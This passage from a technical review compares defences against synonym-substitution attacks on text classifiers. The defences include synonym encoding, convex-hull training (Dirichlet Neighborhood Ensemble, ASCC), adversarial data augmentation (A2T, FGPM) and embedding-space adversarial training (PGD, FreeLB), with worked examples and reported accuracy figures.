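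The attacker can search for harmful synonyms instead of relying on luck. A greedy attack uses one query for the original review and ten to rank the words. It then takes one word at a time, tries its four synonyms and keeps the harmful one. The label flips after eight words and 43 queries in total.

Random swaps help because a classifier does not have to see every dangerous combination. If it learns from one copy that "spotless" is praise, it can apply this to other reviews. Random swaps should work better on short texts, which have fewer combinations, and Jia and colleagues' results fit this. On SNLI, where the attacker could change only one short sentence, random augmentation achieved 68.5 and 70.8 per cent accuracy under attack with two networks. Their certified method achieved 75.0 and 73.7 per cent, so the gap was 3 to 7 points, compared with 32 to 40 on IMDB.

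Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, report similar shortfalls for random augmentation, which scored 46.0 points below their own defence on IMDB and 7.8 below on SNLI. This is probably not independent evidence, because subtracting these gaps from their defence's scores gives 33.0 and 68.5 per cent, the same figures Jia and colleagues had published.

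### Giving a group of synonyms one code

If the harm comes from the classifier treating synonyms differently, one remedy is to make them identical before the classifier sees them. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, call this the Synonym Encoding Method. It builds a table that assigns every word in the dictionary a code, which is itself a word:

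1. Sort the dictionary from the most to the least frequent word.
2. Take the next word that has no code, and find up to 10 neighbours within a distance of 0.5 in the counter-fitted embeddings.
3. If any neighbour already has a code, give the word the code of the closest such neighbour. Otherwise, use the word as its own code.
4. Give the same code to all its neighbours that still lack one, then return to step 2.

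Suppose "perfect" comes first and becomes the code for itself, "spotless" and "flawless". The defender replaces every word with its code, in training and in use. When an attacker submits "Spotless performance by the actor", the network receives "Perfect performance by the actor", so the swap has no effect. The method needs no extra training texts and works with any network.

Merging words carelessly would destroy information, because chains of near-synonyms can connect words with opposite meanings. When Jia and colleagues merged all words connected by such chains, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary fell into one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Dong and colleagues report that an attack did not lower accuracy on IMDB when words were grouped this way, but the grouping itself had already reduced accuracy to 71.3 per cent.

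Starting with frequent words reduces this problem, because common words such as "good" and "bad" receive separate codes before rarer words connect them. When Wang and colleagues processed the dictionary in random order instead, clean accuracy hardly changed but the defence became much weaker.

With the frequency order, BERT's clean accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.3 to 89.5 per cent, and its accuracy under each of three attacks was 89.3 per cent. The attacks had almost no effect, but Wang and colleagues built the codes and the attackers' synonym lists from the same counter-fitted embeddings, so most of the permitted swaps were between words with the same code. An attacker who takes a synonym from WordNet may choose a word with a different code, which would change the network's input. Each attack also used only 200 texts.

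### The region between a word and its synonyms

Instead of merging synonyms, a defender can train the classifier to give the same answer anywhere between them. Suppose that a word u has T permitted options, including u itself, with embeddings v_1 to v_T. Their convex hull is the set of all their weighted averages:

hull(u) = all points w_1·v_1 + … + w_T·v_T, where every w_j ≥ 0 and w_1 + … + w_T = 1

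Real embeddings often have 300 dimensions, but two are enough for an example. Put "perfect" at (1, 1), "spotless" at (5, 1) and "flawless" at (1, 5). The hull is the triangle with these three corners. The weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 give the point

0.5·(1, 1) + 0.25·(5, 1) + 0.25·(1, 5) = (2, 2)

which lies inside the triangle and corresponds to no actual word. A weight of 1 on "spotless" and 0 on the others gives the corner (5, 1), an ordinary word swap.

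If the classifier gives the right label for every combination of points in the hulls of a text's words, no permitted swap can change the label, because every substitute is a corner of a hull. The hull is continuous, so the defender can search it with gradients, which is not possible with separate words. It is also the smallest convex region that contains all the options. The certified method of Jia and colleagues instead uses a box, which in this example is the square with opposite corners at (1, 1) and (5, 5). The square has twice the area of the triangle and includes points near (5, 5) that resemble none of the three words. With 300 dimensions, the excess can be far larger. Having to give the same label throughout this extra space may lower the classifier's accuracy on unaltered text.

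#### Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble

Zhou and colleagues' Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble replaces each word's embedding with a random point from a hull. It draws the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of positive numbers that add up to 1. The parameter α controls how evenly the distribution spreads the weight. When α is close to zero, almost all the weight falls on one word, so the point lies near a corner and resembles an ordinary swap. When α is very large, the weights are nearly equal and the point lies near the centre, about (2.3, 2.3) in the example.

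During training, the hull also includes the synonyms of each synonym, at a lower weight. They are included because the method samples again when the classifier is in use, and by then an attacker may have changed the text. If the attacker has replaced "perfect" with "spotless", the method samples from the hull of "spotless", which may extend beyond that of "perfect". In training, the method draws a random point, takes three gradient steps towards higher error without leaving the hull, and trains on the points it visits. When classifying a text, it averages the predictions over 16 samples.

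Random sampling from the hull gives little protection by itself. Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn and ran the genetic attack on a convolutional network for IMDB reviews. The complete method kept 75.4 per cent accuracy under attack. It kept 40.8 per cent without the gradient search, 30.4 per cent without the synonyms of synonyms, and 17.0 per cent without either, so random points in the hull seem to miss the worst case much as random words do. Averaging the predictions mattered least, since the method still kept 66.0 per cent without it. Random points are useful as starting points for the gradient search, since the method kept only 54.6 per cent when the search started from a randomly chosen word instead.

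#### ASCC

Dong and colleagues' defence, ASCC (adversarial sparse convex combination), searches the hull for the weights that most change the classifier's prediction on each training text, then trains the classifier to keep its prediction at that point. The search adjusts one unrestricted number for each option and passes these numbers through the softmax function. This makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1, so the weighted combination stays inside the hull.

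An unrestricted search tends to end at blends of several words, which no attacker can actually write. ASCC discourages this with a penalty based on the entropy of the weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

entropy = −(w_1·log w_1 + … + w_T·log w_T)

The entropy penalty draws the search towards the corners, where a single word has all the weight. The entropy there is 0, compared with 1.04 for weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. On IMDB, the penalty raised a convolutional network's accuracy under the PWWS attack from 61.6 to 75.7 per cent at the setting Dong and colleagues chose.

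ASCC also trains the embeddings, and much of the protection seems to come from them. Dong and colleagues froze the embeddings from an ASCC model and trained a new LSTM on them in the normal way. The new LSTM was 73.4 per cent accurate under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9 per cent for an LSTM with standard embeddings.

All three methods did well in their developers' own tests with an LSTM on IMDB. Each cell gives accuracy before and after adding the defence:

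| Method | Clean | PWWS | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym Encoding (Wang and colleagues) | 87.3 → 86.8 | 2.2 → 77.3 | 2.6 → 77.0 |
| Dirichlet (Zhou and colleagues) | 89.6 → 87.5 | 2.5 → 84.0 | 14.6 → 84.3 |
| ASCC (Dong and colleagues) | 88.5 → 82.5 | 0.2 → 77.1 | 1.0 → 79.0 |

The rows come from different test samples and implementations, so small differences between the methods mean little. Clean accuracy can also fall much more with other networks. When Dong and colleagues applied ASCC to BERT, accuracy under the genetic attack rose from 16.4 to 70.2 per cent, but clean accuracy fell from 92.2 to 77.5 per cent.

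### When the attacker uses a different synonym list

In all these tests, the defender had trained on the attacker's own synonyms. Li and colleagues measured how much this helps by training BERT classifiers for AG News with and without the attacker's list. Besides the Dirichlet method and ASCC, they tested SAFER, which trains on random synonym swaps and combines predictions over many altered copies. The table shows accuracy under attack:

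| Defence | TextFooler, shared list | TextFooler, separate lists | TextBugger, shared list | TextBugger, separate lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 19.1 | – | 23.5 |
| SAFER | 46.6 | 31.8 | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| Dirichlet | 44.9 | 28.7 | 42.2 | 28.2 |
| ASCC | 39.0 | 28.2 | 44.2 | 37.0 |

When the defence and the attacker used separate synonym lists instead of a shared one, the Dirichlet method's gain over undefended BERT under TextFooler fell from 25.8 points to 9.6, and ASCC's fell from 19.9 to 9.1. More than half of each method's benefit had depended on knowing which words the attacker would use. Clean accuracy was higher with separate lists, by 0.5 points for the Dirichlet method and 0.9 for ASCC.

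In this experiment, about 70 per cent of the words in the defender's synonym list also appeared in the attacker's vocabulary, and for those words, the attacker's list contained 73 per cent of the defender's synonyms. The defender's list was probably worse than the attacker's, because the attacker's synonyms came from counter-fitted embeddings, while the defender's came from GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings without that adjustment. A defender with a separate but better list might lose less.

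Zhou and colleagues got a more encouraging result when they trained with one synonym list and attacked with a different one, TextFooler's. Under attack, their method was on average 30.6 points more accurate on AG News, and 13.4 points more accurate on IMDB, than a baseline trained on attack-generated texts. However, both lists came from counter-fitted embeddings, so they probably shared many words. The result suggests the method can cope with a longer or slightly different list, but it is weaker evidence that the method would withstand an attacker who gets synonyms from WordNet or a language model.

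Sharing the attacker's synonym list with the defence is reasonable for some tests but not others. It allows a fair comparison of training methods if every baseline, including plain random augmentation, receives the same list. Each result is then an upper limit on what the method can do with perfect knowledge of the attacker's vocabulary. Certified defences that guarantee correct predictions for every swap on a stated list also require sharing, since the guarantee covers only that list.

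Sharing a synonym list is much harder to justify for a spam filter or toxicity detector. The operator can sensibly download the same public attack tools as the attacker and train on their default lists, but cannot stop the attacker from using other words. A paper that claims protection in such settings should therefore also give results for separate lists and report what share of the attacker's permitted swaps appear in the defender's list. The 73 per cent figure is the share of the defender's swaps that appear in the attacker's list. A short defensive list could lie entirely within the attacker's and still miss most of the attacker's swaps.

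## Training on texts produced by an attack

Random synonym swaps rarely hit on the few combinations that fool a classifier, whereas an attack program searches for exactly those. Adversarial data augmentation puts the attack's results into the training set:

1. Train a classifier on the original texts in the normal way.
2. Run an attack, such as TextFooler, on the training texts.
3. Keep every edited text that changed a correct label, and give it the label of the text it came from.
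4. Train a new classifier on the original and edited texts together.

"Spotless performance by the actor" fooled the sentiment classifier, so the defender adds it to the training set as a positive review. The defender can stop there or keep repeating steps 2 and 3 during training, since training on one set of edits changes the classifier's weaknesses. Researchers often call these options offline and online augmentation.

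Training works by reducing a loss, which for a single text is usually −log p(correct label). With adversarial examples included, the total for each text becomes

total loss = loss(original text) + α · loss(edited text)

where α sets how much the edited text counts. The classifier gave "Perfect performance by the actor" a positive probability of 0.99, which is a loss of 0.01. It was so sure that the "spotless" version was negative that the positive probability was at most 0.005, a loss of at least 5.3. With α = 1, nearly all the pressure to change the model comes from the edited text.

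The drawback is the time needed to generate the texts. The genetic attack by Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, which was used against earlier defences, took 43.5 seconds per successful attack on a film review, using one graphics card. At that speed, attacking all 25,000 IMDB training reviews once would take over 12 days. Two methods, A2T and the Fast Gradient Projection Method, use faster attacks to make repeated generation practical.

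### A2T

Yoo and Qi designed A2T (short for "attacking to training") in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*. It simplifies TextFooler by replacing two computationally intensive parts.

The first is the word ranking. A2T ranks by gradient instead of by deletion, which saves about 200 queries for an average IMDB review. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to each word's embedding:

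importance of a word = sum of the absolute values in its gradient

The sentence encoder is the second part of the attack that uses a lot of computing resources. TextFooler's encoder can use 9 gigabytes of graphics memory, while A2T uses DistilBERT, a small model that needs a tenth as much. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, TextFooler ran for 17,268 seconds. Changing only the ranking reduced this to 8,760 seconds, and A2T took 5,988 seconds.

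A2T considers 20 replacements per word, changes at most 10 per cent of the words and, during training, makes at most 200 queries per text. The classifier trains for one epoch on clean texts, then for three adversarial epochs. Before each adversarial epoch, the program shuffles the training set and attacks the current model until it has collected new examples equal to 20 per cent of the set, skipping any text on which the attack fails. The attack runs between epochs because its own networks compete with the classifier for graphics memory. When Yoo and Qi varied the share of new examples from 0 to 100 per cent on IMDB, 20 per cent gave the most robust model.

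Yoo and Qi trained on 20,000 IMDB reviews, so each adversarial epoch needs 4,000 adversarial examples. A2T succeeded on 42.9 per cent of test reviews against undefended BERT, which suggests that the first batch would take roughly 9,300 attempts, or 15 hours at six seconds each. The 200-query cap should shorten each attempt, but it also makes failures more common. By the end of training, the success rate had fallen to 12.7 per cent. At that rate, attacking all 20,000 reviews would yield only about 2,500 examples. The program makes one pass through the data, so later epochs may fall short of 4,000.

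The table gives attack success rates against BERT before and after A2T training, with the attack run from scratch each time. MR is a set of short film reviews, and PSO is the particle swarm attack.

| Attack | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9 → 12.7 | 20.9 → 13.2 | 25.4 → 11.5 | 53.3 → 15.6 |
| TextFooler | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 | 55.9 → 57.9 | 97.5 → 92.2 |
| PWWS | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 67.9 → 65.4 | 98.5 → 97.5 |
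| BAE | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 | 37.8 → 34.4 | 76.7 → 75.9 |
| PSO | 43.8 → 16.5 | 81.6 → 73.2 | 40.3 → 26.4 | 92.1 → 89.1 |

Yoo and Qi present A2T as protection against attacks not used in training. The IMDB results support this, with accuracy under TextFooler rising from roughly 14 to 32 per cent. On the other three datasets, the success rates of TextFooler, PWWS and BAE fell by about 5 percentage points at most, and TextFooler succeeded slightly more often against the defended Yelp model than against the undefended one. A2T trains on small, strictly filtered edits, which probably leaves the model unprepared for attacks with looser limits.

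Some of the benefit also comes from having more text. Yoo and Qi trained another BERT, without any attack, on a similar number of reviews that they had translated into German and back. A2T's success rate on IMDB fell from 42.9 to 33.1 per cent, which was about a third of the reduction that A2T training achieved.

Clean accuracy rose by 0.2 to 0.5 points on the three review datasets and fell by 0.1 on SNLI. A variant called A2T-MLM takes replacement words from a masked language model, which fills in hidden words. Training with it lowered BERT's clean accuracy on all four datasets, including by 2.4 points on SNLI, and raised TextFooler's success rate on Yelp from 55.9 to 67.7 per cent. Yoo and Qi suspect that the language model often proposes words that fit the sentence but change its meaning.

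The TextAttack library includes the attack as a recipe, A2TYoo2021. The default is the synonym version, and setting mlm=True switches to the masked-language-model version. A paper that reports "A2T" should state which version it used.

### The Fast Gradient Projection Method and logit pairing

A2T uses the gradient to decide which words to attack first, but still queries the model to compare replacements. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, use the gradient for both. They estimate the effect of each swap as

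estimated rise in loss = (synonym's embedding − word's embedding) · gradient

where the dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Take the earlier two-dimensional example, with "perfect" at (1, 1), "spotless" at (5, 1) and "flawless" at (1, 5), and suppose that the gradient at "perfect" is (0.2, −0.1). Moving to "spotless" is a step of (4, 0), with an estimated rise of 0.8. Moving to "flawless" is a step of (0, 4), with an estimated change of −0.4. The method picks "spotless" without submitting either version.

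It does this for every word and makes the single swap with the highest estimate. It then recomputes the gradient and repeats until the label changes, altering at most a quarter of the words. Synonyms must be within a distance of 0.5 in the counter-fitted embeddings. The program fixes each word's list at the start, so repeated swaps in one position cannot drift from the original meaning.

These estimates are sometimes wrong for whole-word swaps, but the attack still works. On AG News it reduced a convolutional network's accuracy from 87.5 to 37.5 per cent, the same as PWWS. An improved genetic attack reduced it further, to 30.0 per cent.

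The gradient method is reportedly about 20 times faster than the next fastest synonym attack, a greedy search. To attack 200 AG News items on an LSTM, the gradient method took 29 seconds, the greedy search 643, PWWS 28,203 and the improved genetic attack 47,142. At these rates, one full round on the 120,000 training items would take about five hours with the gradient method, four and a half days with the greedy search and more than six months with PWWS. The PWWS time probably reflects the code as much as the algorithm, since PWWS took only 122 seconds on the convolutional network and was faster than the greedy search there.

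With so cheap an attack, Wang and colleagues could generate examples against the current model throughout training. They also added a term called logit pairing, which penalises the classifier for giving the two versions of a text different raw scores:

total loss = α · loss(original) + (1 − α) · loss(edited) + λ · distance(logits of original, logits of edited)

They set both α and λ to 0.5. The last term matters most once the classifier labels both versions correctly. Suppose the original review has logits of 2.3 and −2.3, and the "spotless" version now has 1.0 and −1.0. The classifier labels both positive, and the edited text's loss has fallen to 0.13, or 0.06 after weighting. The distance between the two pairs of logits is still 1.84, or 0.92 after weighting. Training therefore continues to bring the two pairs closer together when the ordinary loss has little effect.

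Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately on AG News. The figures are accuracy under PWWS:

| Network | Normal training | Adversarial training | With logit pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 37.5 | 77.0 | 88.0 |
| LSTM | 30.0 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| Two-directional LSTM | 29.0 | 86.5 | 87.5 |

Most of the gain came from the adversarial examples, and pairing added 1 to 11 points. When the convolutional network trained on clean texts with the pairing term but without the loss on edited texts, its accuracy under PWWS was 33.5 per cent, lower than with no defence. The complete method reduced clean accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 points on AG News. On Yahoo! Answers, a harder task with ten topics, it raised an LSTM's accuracy under PWWS from 12.5 to 68.5 per cent and reduced clean accuracy from 75.1 to 74.2 per cent.

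These are by far the best results for training on attack-generated texts, but they should be read with some caution. Each attack used only 200 texts, so a difference of 1 point is two texts. The networks were all small and trained from scratch, and none was BERT or RoBERTa. The synonym lists follow the same rule as an earlier paper from the group, which introduced the improved genetic attack, so the defence had probably trained on much the same words that this attack used. The LSTM's accuracy was also 88.0 per cent under each of four attacks. Swapping those synonyms may no longer affect the classifier's predictions, but such uniform scores are also a reason to correct the model's confidence and attack it again.

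### Results when the examples are made only once

The best-known negative result comes from Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*. They ran their genetic attack on an LSTM trained on IMDB, added 1,000 adversarial texts to its training set and trained a new model from scratch. The new model labelled almost all of the added texts correctly but was no more robust than the original on the test set. Later papers have not always reported this accurately. Wang and colleagues, for example, cite it as evidence that such training brings a limited improvement.

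Alzantot and colleagues took the failure as a sign of how varied their attack's edits are, but the experiment was small and they called it preliminary. A thousand texts is 4 per cent of the IMDB training set, and the near-perfect score on those texts suggests that the network had memorised them. The result is good evidence that training on a small, fixed batch of examples does not protect against a strong search, but weak evidence about using larger batches or generating new examples repeatedly.

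Si and colleagues generated more examples and attacked larger models. For each attack, they trained on that attack's own examples and then ran it afresh. The table shows accuracy under attack before and after:

| Model and dataset | PWWS | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 14.8 → 27.2 | 3.0 → 9.0 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 28.4 → 25.3 | 5.4 → 9.7 |
| BERT, IMDB | 24.2 → 25.8 | 1.6 → 3.1 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 28.1 → 24.8 | 6.4 → 12.5 |
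| RoBERTa, AG News | 47.5 → 67.0 | 25.5 → 44.6 |

Si and colleagues conclude that conventional augmentation is ineffective against a fresh attack. This fits the IMDB results well, where changing only the seed moved RoBERTa's accuracy under PWWS by more than 11 points, but not the AG News results, where the same method gained 19 points under both attacks. The claim that adversarial data augmentation "does not work" therefore depends on the dataset.

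A cheaper method can do just as well. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, compared one-off attack examples with random swaps from the same synonym lists. They tested every model with both TextFooler and their own best-first search, which can return to an edit that it had passed over, and counted a text as correct only if both attacks failed. The table shows the results for BERT on IMDB, with training time as a multiple of normal training:

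| Training texts added | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2 | 1 |
| 12 random copies per text | 60.1 | 11.5 |
| TextFooler, made once | 49.0 | 56.1 |
| Best-first search, made once | 54.3 | 60.0 |
| TextFooler, remade | 67.4 | 58.0 |
| Best-first search, remade | 78.9 | 270.7 |

Training on twelve random copies of each text worked better than training on one adversarial example per text, and took about a fifth of the compute. Twelve copies add more texts than one example does, but even four random copies reached 57.0 per cent in 4.5 times the normal training time. A paper whose only augmentation baseline is one-off adversarial augmentation may therefore be comparing its new method with a rather weak baseline that is also slow to train.

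### Making the examples once or remaking them

In Ivgi and Berant's experiment, regenerating the examples at every training step worked far better than generating them once. Each training batch was half clean texts and half texts the attack had just edited to fool the current model. With TextFooler, regenerating the examples added 18 points and took hardly any longer. Several of the IMDB figures come from single runs because training took so long, but the gaps are much larger than the spread of about 2 points across repeated runs.

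Ivgi and Berant also ran their own version of the genetic attack on the same IMDB models. Accuracy under attack was 54.1 per cent without a defence, 56.7 per cent with TextFooler examples generated once and 73.7 per cent with regenerated examples. The small gain from adding examples once is similar to Alzantot and colleagues' 2018 result, but regenerating them brought a large gain against the same kind of attack.

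Si and colleagues found the opposite. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2 with adversarial examples and mixup together, first with examples from a fully trained model and then with a fresh set from the current model at each epoch:

| Setting | PWWS | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level mixup, made once | 36.74 | 13.78 |
| Token-level mixup, remade each epoch | 28.45 | 6.26 |
| Sentence-level mixup, made once | 41.85 | 16.80 |
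| Sentence-level mixup, remade each epoch | 28.78 | 7.69 |

Undefended RoBERTa scored 28.39 and 5.44 per cent, so remaking the examples removed nearly all the benefit. Si and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model has barely learned the task in the first few epochs, so almost any edit can fool it and the resulting examples are too easy to be useful later. A fully trained model yields harder examples from the start.

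The explanation is plausible, and A2T partly avoids the problem because its first attack comes after a clean epoch. But Yoo and Qi did not test a version of A2T that makes its examples only once, so their results don't show whether the explanation is right. Ivgi and Berant's results are some evidence against it, since they apparently attacked the model from the first training step and still did well. This may be because they remade the examples at every step, so harder examples replaced the easy early ones within minutes. With one new set per epoch, the classifier trains on each set for a whole epoch, including the poor ones.

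Chance may also have contributed. Si and colleagues report one figure per setting, and when they fine-tuned undefended RoBERTa on SST-2 with three seeds, its accuracy under TextFooler was 3.29, 5.82 and 9.34 per cent. That 6-point range is not much smaller than the 7.5-point difference between 13.78 and 6.26. All four comparisons point the same way, but they come from only two pairs of training settings. The dataset matters too. SST-2 sentences are short, and under Ivgi and Berant's strict limits each had about 28 permitted variants on average. In that setting, remaking TextFooler's examples raised accuracy under attack only from 83.5 to 84.0 per cent.

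On balance, the evidence favours regenerating the adversarial examples during training, at least for long texts, once the model has learned the task. Someone who can run only one adversarial baseline should train for one epoch on clean data and then regenerate examples as A2T does. A baseline whose examples are generated only once should be labelled "made once" in the results table, because readers could otherwise mistake its weakness for a weakness of adversarial training in general.

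### Signs that the training has gone wrong

In Si and colleagues' tests, adding TextFooler examples to the training data reduced RoBERTa's clean accuracy on SST-2 from 94.6 to 92.8 per cent. A small loss may be acceptable in exchange for robustness, but it can also mean that the examples are bad. Morris and colleagues found that training on TextFooler's output lowered a model's accuracy, while training on the output of their stricter version of the attack did not. If clean accuracy drops by more than a point or so, it makes sense to check the edited texts before adjusting anything else.

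**Edits can change the true label.** During a test, an invalid edit counts one error unfairly against the classifier. In training it does more harm, because the classifier learns from a wrong label. *TCAB* (2022), a large collection of attacked texts, includes a negative review in which the improved genetic attack changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic". A defender who adds that text with its old label trains the classifier to associate "enthusiastic" with negative reviews. Ivgi and Berant similarly found that TextFooler's rules allowed "compelling" to become "unconvincing" in a positive review.

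Such edits are common. When five people judged each of 5,581 attacked texts from the *TCAB* collection, only 67.6 per cent had kept their label. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that five of the nine attacks they studied produced texts that readers mislabelled more than a quarter of the time. If a defender adds adversarial texts equal to 20 per cent of the training set and a third of them no longer fit their labels, more than 5 per cent of the enlarged set is mislabelled.

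Stricter filters reduce the problem. Ivgi and Berant rejected swaps that changed a word's part of speech, made the sentence much less probable according to the language model GPT-2, or changed the meaning of the surrounding passage too much. Graduate students then labelled 96.0 per cent of the attacked IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 98.0 per cent of the originals. Reading 50 or 100 of the edited texts before training is a quick check, but few papers report doing it.

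**Gains disappear when the attack is run again.** On Yelp, for example, Yoo and Qi collected 1,000 TextFooler examples that had fooled normally trained BERT, and the A2T-trained model labelled 87.2 per cent of them correctly. But when they ran TextFooler afresh on the A2T-trained model, the attack succeeded 57.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.9 per cent before the defence. On the short MR reviews, the A2T-trained model labelled 57.6 per cent of the old examples correctly, but a fresh attack succeeded almost as often as before the defence.

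A gain may also persist against a fresh run of the training attack but disappear under a different attack. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, reports that adversarial training strengthens models against the types of attack used in training. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied models that rank search results or score chatbot answers, and found that robustness gained by training against one kind of attack often did not transfer to others. A test of this defence should include at least fresh runs of the training attack and one held-out attack, with the two results in separate columns.

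## Adversarial training on word embeddings

Attack programs are slow because they have to search for real words. Embedding-space adversarial training avoids that search by shifting a training text's embeddings, so it produces no altered text and needs no synonym list. The method often raises clean accuracy. Researchers have disagreed about whether it protects against attacks on real text, which depends largely on how far the embeddings move during training.

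### The min-max objective

Most versions of the method aim at the same goal:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(f_θ(X + δ), y) ]

- x is a training text and y is its correct label.
- X is the table of the text's embeddings, with one row per token.
- δ (delta) is the shift, a table of the same size that the program adds to X.
- ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
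- ε (epsilon) is the limit on that length, so the permitted shifts form a ball around X.
- f_θ is the classifier, and θ (theta) stands for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- L is the loss for that text.

The inner part finds the permitted shift that gives each text its highest loss. The outer part searches for parameters that keep those losses small. With ε = 0, the formula describes normal training.

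*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) explains why a simple alternating procedure can work. The procedure finds the worst shift for the current parameters, then updates the parameters as if the shifted input were an ordinary training example. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem shows that this update moves the parameters in a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. The theorem applies only if the procedure has found the true worst shift, which is generally impossible for a neural network. The methods below differ mainly in how they approximate that shift.

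### Miyato's single step

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, brought the idea to text. Their method takes one step, as far as the limit allows:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings. Dividing by ‖g‖ keeps only the gradient's direction, so the shift always has length ε.

In this example, "perfect" is again at (1, 1), but the gradient there is now (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5 and direction (0.6, −0.8). With ε = 0.5, the shift is (0.3, −0.4) and the embedding moves to (1.3, 0.6). If the loss were linear, it would rise by ε times the gradient's length, or 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The program updates the parameters to reduce the sum of the losses at both points.

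The network could make adversarial perturbations ineffective by learning longer embeddings. A shift of 0.5 substantially changes a vector of length 1.4 but barely changes one of length 140. Miyato and colleagues therefore rescaled the embeddings so that each dimension had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the training texts, weighting words by frequency.

On IMDB, adversarial training reduced an LSTM's error rate on unaltered reviews from 7.39 to 6.21 per cent. Random shifts to the embeddings reduced it only to 7.20 per cent. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so a random shift barely changes the loss.

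A variant called virtual adversarial training penalises the classifier for giving the original and shifted embeddings different probabilities. This penalty needs no labels, so the classifier can also learn from unlabelled text. With 50,000 unlabelled reviews, the method reduced the IMDB error rate to 5.91 per cent, but it raised the error rate on short film-review snippets from 17.9 to 19.1 per cent. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the unlabelled texts overwhelmed the few labelled ones.

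The training also changed the embeddings. "Bad" was the third-closest word to "good" before training and the nineteenth-closest afterwards. Training a classifier to keep its prediction under small shifts in the embeddings favours moving words with opposite sentiments apart.

Miyato and colleagues proposed adversarial training on word embeddings to make classifiers more accurate. They did not propose it as a defence because, they wrote, a shifted embedding matches no word and an attacker presumably cannot reach the embedding layer.

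### Projected gradient descent

A single long step can miss the worst point, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

new δ = Π(δ + α · g / ‖g‖)

Here α is the length of one step, and Π projects the shift δ back into the ball of radius ε. If the shift is longer than ε, the projection multiplies it by ε / ‖δ‖, which shortens it to length ε without changing its direction.

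In the example, let α = 0.3 and ε = 0.5, and start with no shift. The gradient directions are invented:

| Step | Gradient direction | Shift before projection | Length | Shift after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.18, −0.24) | 0.30 | (0.18, −0.24) |
| 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.42, −0.42) | 0.59 | (0.35, −0.35) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (0.65, −0.35) | 0.74 | (0.44, −0.24) |

The first step stays inside the ball, so projection changes nothing. The second and third steps leave the ball, and projection shortens the shift to length 0.5 each time. The embedding ends at (1.44, 0.76), whereas the single step reached (1.3, 0.6).

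Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, while normal training needs only one of each per batch. Training with ten steps therefore takes roughly ten times as long. That is still far less work per text than TextFooler's hundreds of queries.

### What FreeLB changes

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, noticed that PGD training wastes most of its work. The backward pass that gives the gradient for the shift can also give the gradient for the parameters at almost no extra cost. PGD training throws the second gradient away at every step and trains only on the final shift. FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", keeps it:

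1. Start from a small random shift.
2. Compute the loss at the shifted embeddings, and from it the gradients for the shift and for the parameters.
3. Add 1/K of the parameter gradient to a running total, where K is the number of steps.
4. Move the shift uphill by α and project it back into the ball.
5. After K rounds of steps 2 to 4, update the parameters once, using the total.

If FreeLB followed the path in the table, it would train on the starting point and on the shifts after steps 1 and 2, each with a weight of one third. The classifier therefore learns from points at several distances from the original text, as if each batch were K times as large. The earlier method FreeAT also reuses these gradients but updates the parameters after every step, so each shift is slightly out of date by the time the network trains on it.

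FreeLB also needs care with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. If different parts are off at each step, each step raises the loss of a slightly different network, so Zhu and colleagues keep the same parts off for all K steps. With RoBERTa on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, this raised the score from 69.31 to 71.12, compared with 67.57 for normal training.

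The gains on unaltered text are modest but consistent. FreeLB raised BERT's overall score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. Zhu and colleagues did not consider security and measured robustness only in the embedding space, by searching near each text for the largest rise in loss. On CoLA, the median rise was 0.00061 after normal training, 0.00014 after FreeLB and 0.0128 after PGD, so PGD made the model more sensitive to shifts in the embeddings. On two other tasks, both methods made it less sensitive, FreeLB more so than PGD.

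### Why a shifted embedding is not a word

Zhu and colleagues call their embedding-space attacker "strictly stronger" than one who edits text, because it can make changes that no edit could. This is true only if the ball is large enough to contain the word swaps. In the example, "spotless" is at (5, 1), a distance of 4 from "perfect", but the ball's radius is 0.5. A classifier could resist every shift in the ball and still mislabel the review when "spotless" replaces "perfect".

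*SemRoDe* (2024) makes the same point about real embeddings. Replacing a word adds a large shift to its embedding. The shift differs for every pair of words, so it is hard to choose a suitable limit on its size in advance. The usual limit in adversarial training, which *SemRoDe* gives as 0.5, is small by comparison.

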